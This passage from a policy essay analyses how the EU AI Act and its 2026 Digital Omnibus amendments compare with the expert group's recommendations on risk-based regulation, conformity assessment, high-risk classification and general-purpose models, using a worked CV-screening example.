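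| Checks before deployment | Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Providers assess most Annex III systems themselves |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights, with consultation | Fundamental rights impact assessment by some deployers (Article 27) | Most private companies are exempt, and nobody has to consult the people affected |
| Procedures for redress | Complaints to an authority (Article 85) and a right to an explanation of some decisions (Article 86) | No compensation under the Act itself |

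The group had left open who should carry out the advance check. In the White Paper, the European Commission leaned towards independent bodies, which it suggested member states could designate, and wrote that "independent assessment will increase trust and ensures objectivity". The Act keeps such bodies for many regulated products, but among the uses in Annex III only biometric systems can require one. For exam marking, credit scoring and recruitment, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it complies. Although an honest provider will learn something from this assessment, a careless one can pass it unless an authority later asks for the documents.

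The group asked for a rights assessment of systems that private organisations deploy, but Article 27 applies mainly to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. Banks that score people's credit and insurers that price life or health insurance must also do the assessment. An ordinary private employer need not, even if it rejects thousands of applicants with the help of AI, although the Act counts recruitment as high-risk. There is a case for putting public authorities first, since people can't take their business elsewhere, but that doesn't explain why these employers have no such duty.

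Redress was weak in the first draft, and critics objected that people affected by AI had no way to complain. Under Article 85 of the final text, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on sale. Gil Gasiola repeats the earlier criticism, but it no longer applies. A person who has lost a job or a loan through a high-risk system can also ask the deployer what part the system played in the decision. To get compensation, they have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination or product liability.

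The Act's recitals, which explain its aims but create no duties, give more credit to the Guidelines than to the Recommendations. Recital 26 states the central idea of the Recommendations, that rules should fit the intensity and scope of the risk, but doesn't mention the group. Recital 27 names the group and lists its seven requirements as ethical principles. It encourages companies and standards organisations to take these principles into account and states that they should "serve as a basis for the drafting of codes of conduct", which are voluntary.

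For high-risk systems, other articles still make several of the seven requirements binding, including human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency. But the Act leaves the wellbeing of society and the environment to voluntary codes, and the Commission had already omitted it from the requirements it proposed in the White Paper. This requirement is also the hardest of the seven to check in a single product, because harm to public debate or the climate usually comes from many systems together.

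### A CV-screening tool on its way to market

Suppose a company plans to launch a tool in 2028 that reads CVs and ranks applicants for employers. The company must first determine whether the tool is an AI system. A program that infers a ranking from data about past recruits qualifies, but a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by surname does not.

Next, the company checks the list of banned practices. Ranking CVs is not on it, but a version that guessed applicants' emotions from video interviews could fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work. Annex I does not apply because the tool is not a medical device or a toy, but Annex III covers AI for recruiting and selecting people, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. The tool is therefore high-risk unless the company can show that one of the exemptions applies.

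The company now has to build the tool to the Act's requirements. It sets up a process to find and reduce risks, such as the tool marking down women who have taken parental leave. It checks that the training data are representative enough for the tool's purpose, and it tests the tool's accuracy. It writes the technical documentation, builds in logging, and gives employers instructions explaining what the tool can and cannot do. The design must let a recruiter understand a ranking well enough to disregard it.

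The company then carries out a conformity assessment, checking its own documentation and quality management against the requirements. It signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark, and registers the tool in an EU database. It can then sell the tool to employers, and nobody outside the company has to examine the software first.

The employer has duties too. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the tool. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the tool's role, and the logs should make it possible to give one. If the company later substantially modifies the tool, it has to repeat the assessment.

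### The law after the Digital Omnibus

The company in this example plans to launch in 2028 because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The rules for Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed the change in November 2025 and that the Official Journal published it on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

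The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would help providers comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those providers. The delay in standards follows partly from the kind of law the expert group had wanted, one based on principles rather than prescriptive rules. If a law demands an "appropriate" level of accuracy, someone still has to work out what that means for a recruitment tool. The EU gave much of this work to standards organisations, and companies were waiting for them to finish.

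The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

| Date | Rules that apply from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50; authorities begin to enforce the rules that already apply |
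| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking synthetic content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products covered by Annex I |

In early December 2026, everything in the first four rows of the table applies, but the high-risk rules, which contain most of what the group had asked for, do not yet apply. They will take effect 16 months later than originally planned for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems.

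The Omnibus also changed the content of the Act. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The Act already let small and medium-sized companies use simplified documentation, and the Omnibus extends this to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown that category. Machinery now comes under its own safety law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

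As written, the new prohibitions are stricter, but they work differently from most of the older ones. They ban apps whose purpose is to undress people in photographs without consent. They also ban general image generators that can foreseeably produce such pictures and lack reasonable safeguards. For these generators, the ban is closer to a safety requirement than to a red line, because a provider can comply by adding effective safeguards, whereas no safeguard would make a banned form of social scoring legal.

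The delay can exempt some systems long after the new date, because a high-risk system put on the market before then doesn't have to meet the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council clarified that this exemption covers the type and model, so the provider can keep selling new copies. A CV-screening tool launched in November 2027 could stay on sale to private employers for years without a conformity assessment. This gives companies a reason to launch early and put off improvements, although software that needs frequent redesign will soon lose the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

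Because of the postponement, duties that were meant to apply together now start at different times. If a chatbot interviews and ranks a job applicant in early 2027, the provider must make sure she knows she is talking to a machine. But the Act will not yet require anyone to check how the machine ranks her, so she will have to rely on older discrimination and data protection laws.

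## Do the Act's categories track risk?

The expert group wanted stricter rules for riskier AI, and the AI Act tries to achieve this mainly by listing uses. A list can include harmless systems or leave out dangerous ones, and critics accuse the Act of both. Some also doubt that companies can tell which category their systems are in, or that anyone will check. A list of uses also can't classify a general-purpose model whose uses nobody knows yet.

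### Lists of uses

The legal scholar Martin Ebers supports risk-based regulation but thinks much of the AI Act is not risk-based. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, disclosed in *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024) that it had commissioned an earlier version of his study. The association has an interest in lighter rules, though it called the study independent. Readers can check most of his claims against the text of the Act.

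Ebers objects that the Act sorts systems by typical cases rather than by the danger each one poses. A program that finds duplicate records or improves the wording of a text can fall under Annex III because of where people use it, and its provider then has to show that it qualifies for an exemption. But a health app that does not count as a medical device may escape the high-risk rules even though it affects patients. Ebers also criticises the Act for not covering autonomous weapons or self-driving cars. These examples are weaker, because defence is mainly a matter for national governments and cars have their own EU safety laws, to which the EU can add AI requirements.

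Ebers also found little evidence to support the lists. The Act gives criteria that the Commission must consider when it changes Annex III, but no official document explains how anyone applied them to the original list. The European Parliament and national governments added further uses with little or no justification. Ebers concludes that the categories are a political compromise and "largely arbitrary". That goes too far for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, which can plainly do serious harm, but he is right that a company whose system falls into a stricter category can't find out why.

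Ebers's third complaint is that the Act doesn't weigh benefits. Suppose an opaque program finds 95 of every 100 tumours and a transparent one finds 85. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer accept some risks if the benefits outweigh them, but he thinks it is unclear whether the AI Act does too. The Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently" transparent, and he suggests that regulators could read that word leniently where a more opaque system would save lives. The Commission must also consider benefits when it adds uses to Annex III, but Ebers wants them to be a separate criterion rather than one factor among many.

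*AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024), which was based on drafts of the Act, proposed judging risk in concrete scenarios instead of broad areas of use. It borrowed a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which risk depends on hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. For a program that marks tests, the hazard is a wrong mark and the exposure is the number of pupils who might get one. Vulnerability is how much a wrong mark would hurt them, and response is what people do about it, such as having a teacher re-mark the test. A weekly spelling quiz and a university entrance exam differ greatly on these measures, but Annex III covers the evaluation of learning outcomes without distinguishing between them.

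Novelli and colleagues would then test whether the rules for a category restrict some values far more than they protect others. If so, the system is in the wrong category for that scenario.

The best argument for the Act's lists is that they give companies legal certainty. A developer can read Annex III before it spends any money, whereas a scenario assessment needs facts that often only the developer's customers have. The Commission also reviews Annex III every year and may add, amend or remove uses, but only within the eight existing areas. Covering a dangerous use outside those areas requires new legislation.

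The Act also makes some room for individual cases. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does only one or more of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
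- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

This exemption doesn't cover a system with a listed use if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, health or behaviour. A tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs almost certainly does this, so its provider could not avoid the high-risk rules by calling the ranking "preparatory".

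The exemption addresses part of Ebers's complaint, but it makes the list less certain. Smuha and Yeung object in *The European Union's AI Act* that a list offers little legal certainty if providers can decide for themselves that they don't belong on it. However, the authorities can overrule a provider that claims the exemption.

### How many systems are high-risk?

In the impact assessment for its 2021 proposal, the Commission assumed that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. In March 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tested the draft rules on 106 systems used in business functions such as marketing, production and human resources. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample therefore lay between 18% and 58%.

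These figures do not refute the Commission's estimate, because appliedAI selected its systems rather than drawing a random sample of all AI, and negotiators later changed the draft. The 40% is more informative than the 18%, because it means that an organisation that knew both the technology and the draft could not classify two systems in five. Most of the doubtful cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

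The Act requires the Commission to clear up such doubts with guidelines and practical examples. The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. It extended the consultation to 23 July and promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

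The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) rely heavily on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat the system as high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if other materials contradict it. For example, a company that sells a writing assistant could not avoid the classification by forbidding its use in recruitment if its advertisements showed a manager using it to rank applicants.

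If the company excludes recruitment everywhere and an employer uses the assistant to rank applicants, the employer may have changed the system's purpose and so taken on the provider's duties. That is fair, since the employer created the risk. But an employer with twelve staff would have to produce technical documentation that probably only the developer could write.

### Who checks the provider?

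Once a system counts as high-risk, its provider still makes many of the judgements about how dangerous it is. Smuha, who coordinated the expert group, and Karen Yeung, a former member, consider this the Act's main weakness. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable", but the provider initially decides what counts as acceptable. For example, the developer of lending software may accept an error rate that rejected borrowers would not.

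Providers can also follow official technical standards, in which case the law presumes that they comply and anyone who disagrees has to prove otherwise. Smuha and Yeung doubt that standards bodies know enough about fundamental rights to write them, because companies dominate these bodies and most of their experts are engineers and computer scientists. This doubt is based partly on the pilot of the expert group's own checklist, in which the request to consider effects on fundamental rights mystified most respondents.

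Their evidence that self-assessment fails comes from other products. They cite a study by Derek Larson and Sara Jordan, who compared toy recalls over two years in the United States, where independent bodies must verify that toys are safe, and in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own. Recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. But recalls also depend on how hard the authorities look for faulty toys, so self-certification may not explain all of the difference.

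Smuha and Yeung's other example is the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone. About 40,000 women in France received them. A reputable German body had certified the implants after auditing PIP's quality management, without having to inspect the implants themselves. The case shows that outside assessment can fail too, at least when the assessor examines paperwork and not the product.

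What can outsiders see under the AI Act? Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, describes a system of "qualified transparency", in which official bodies may look at company secrets but must keep them confidential. Their access varies:

| Body | What it may examine | When |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authorities | Documentation and the data used for training and testing; source code if other checks are not enough | Mainly after a system is on sale |
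| Notified bodies (approved independent assessors) | Largely the same material, but not source code; they may run their own tests | Before sale, if the law requires it or the provider chooses it |
| Authorities that protect fundamental rights | Documentation; they may request tests if it is insufficient | When their work requires it |
| AI Office (part of the Commission) | Documentation and other information about general-purpose models | While supervising their developers |

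These powers are considerable, and a provider can't avoid them by claiming that its algorithm is a trade secret. But Söderlund expects outside checks before sale to remain marginal for Annex III systems, since most providers are allowed to assess their own systems. She contrasts this with EU medical device law, which requires an outside assessment of software that recommends or makes decisions, and asks whether some AI for policing or social benefits is any less dangerous.

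The expert group wanted independent auditors to be able to examine AI applications that are safety-critical or affect fundamental rights. Officials can now do this, in some respects more thoroughly than the group asked. Researchers and campaign groups have no such right of access. An authority needs sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk before evaluating it, and that reason will often have to come from a complaint. A rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, so a bias that shows up only across thousands of decisions may give nobody grounds to complain.

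There are respectable reasons for not requiring an outside assessment of every system. A system that passes an assessor's tests may still fail on other data or change after release. The Commission also wanted to limit costs and let the supply of qualified assessors grow. Requiring an assessment that nobody is available to carry out would in effect ban the product. The Commission can later extend compulsory outside assessment to other Annex III systems without a new law. But Söderlund warns, from the experience of data protection authorities, that the regulators who have to make up for missing checks may lack money and staff.

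### Models without a fixed use

The group's argument depended on judging AI largely by its use, which is difficult when one model can write advertisements, tutor children and screen applicants. The Act therefore regulates general-purpose models separately. The European Parliamentary Research Service describes the rules for these models as based on capabilities, unlike the risk-based rules for AI systems. All providers of general-purpose models must respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training content, and most must also document the model. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

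A model poses systemic risk, roughly, if its reach or its possible harm to health, safety, rights or society could have a significant effect across the EU and spread through the products built on it. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and stays just below the threshold, while the same model trained on 20 trillion tokens needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses it. The calculation does not depend on what the model will be used for.

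Ebers argues that this contradicts the risk-based approach, since smaller models can be just as risky. He attributes the threshold to lobbying by France and Germany, which wanted to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that a model either has systemic risk or doesn't, so the rules abandon proportionality. But the same objection would apply to the high-risk category, since a system is also either high-risk or not. Carey argues more convincingly that the systemic-risk category stands in for uncertainty about what these models might do, rather than measuring a known danger, and that it leaves developers to work out much of its meaning.

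The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor measure of its danger. But a developer can estimate it before training ends, and a regulator can use it without predicting anyone's behaviour. Exceeding the threshold also creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold.

The expert group anticipated this kind of uncertainty. It wrote in the Ethics Guidelines that a risk-based approach should keep long-term concerns under review because of "unknown unknowns" and "black swans", or rare, unforeseen events with enormous effects. These concerns included AI with general, human-like abilities, and the group called for regular reassessment. A rule that waited for reliable probabilities would come too late for a black swan. If reviewing such concerns is part of a risk-based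 approach, a category that reflects uncertainty is consistent with that approach.

But the Act leaves much of this reassessment to the companies. Smuha and Yeung note that developers of systemic-risk models may conduct their own evaluations and don't need an outside audit or a licence. Carey also sees a gap between the rules for models and those for the products built on them. A chatbot that millions of people consult for news could affect an election even if it isn't intended for any use listed in Annex III. The developer of its model must then consider the risk to society, while a separate company that runs the chatbot may have few obligations beyond transparency.

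The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus did not change, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The Office can demand documents, evaluate models with the help of independent experts and order a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that national representatives on the European AI Board discussed enforcement priorities and recent incidents on 17 September.

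### More time for the high-risk rules

In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (September 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Digital Omnibus "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain" without repairing the high-risk rules. She welcomes the new ban on sexual deepfakes as a real improvement, but thinks the Act's main problems lie in its design. The technical standards have to suit fields as different as healthcare and policing, and too few assessors are qualified under all the laws that can apply to one product. She also criticises the computation threshold because only a few leading developers can tell whether they have crossed it, though this matters less than it seems, since few others come close to it.

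The record on standards mostly supports her. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026. That month, the European Parliamentary Research Service reported that the rest were still in development.

The late arrival of national authorities is a better defence of the delay than the missing standards. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that standards are voluntary, because companies can show compliance in other ways, whereas the Act can't work without national authorities to enforce it. The law firm CMS defended the Commission's original proposal as "practical optimisation", not deregulation. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* takes the opposite view of the final deal, and argues that the Commission should have provided guidance, resources and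 timely standards instead of reopening the law. The two positions partly concern different texts, but Caroli's point is hard to answer from either side, because an authority that doesn't exist can't inspect anything, whatever date the law sets.

Raposo adds that uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that EU banks welcomed the delay. A large bank can use it to prepare for several interpretations of the law. A start-up with one product will more likely wait for the standards, one of which was available by October.
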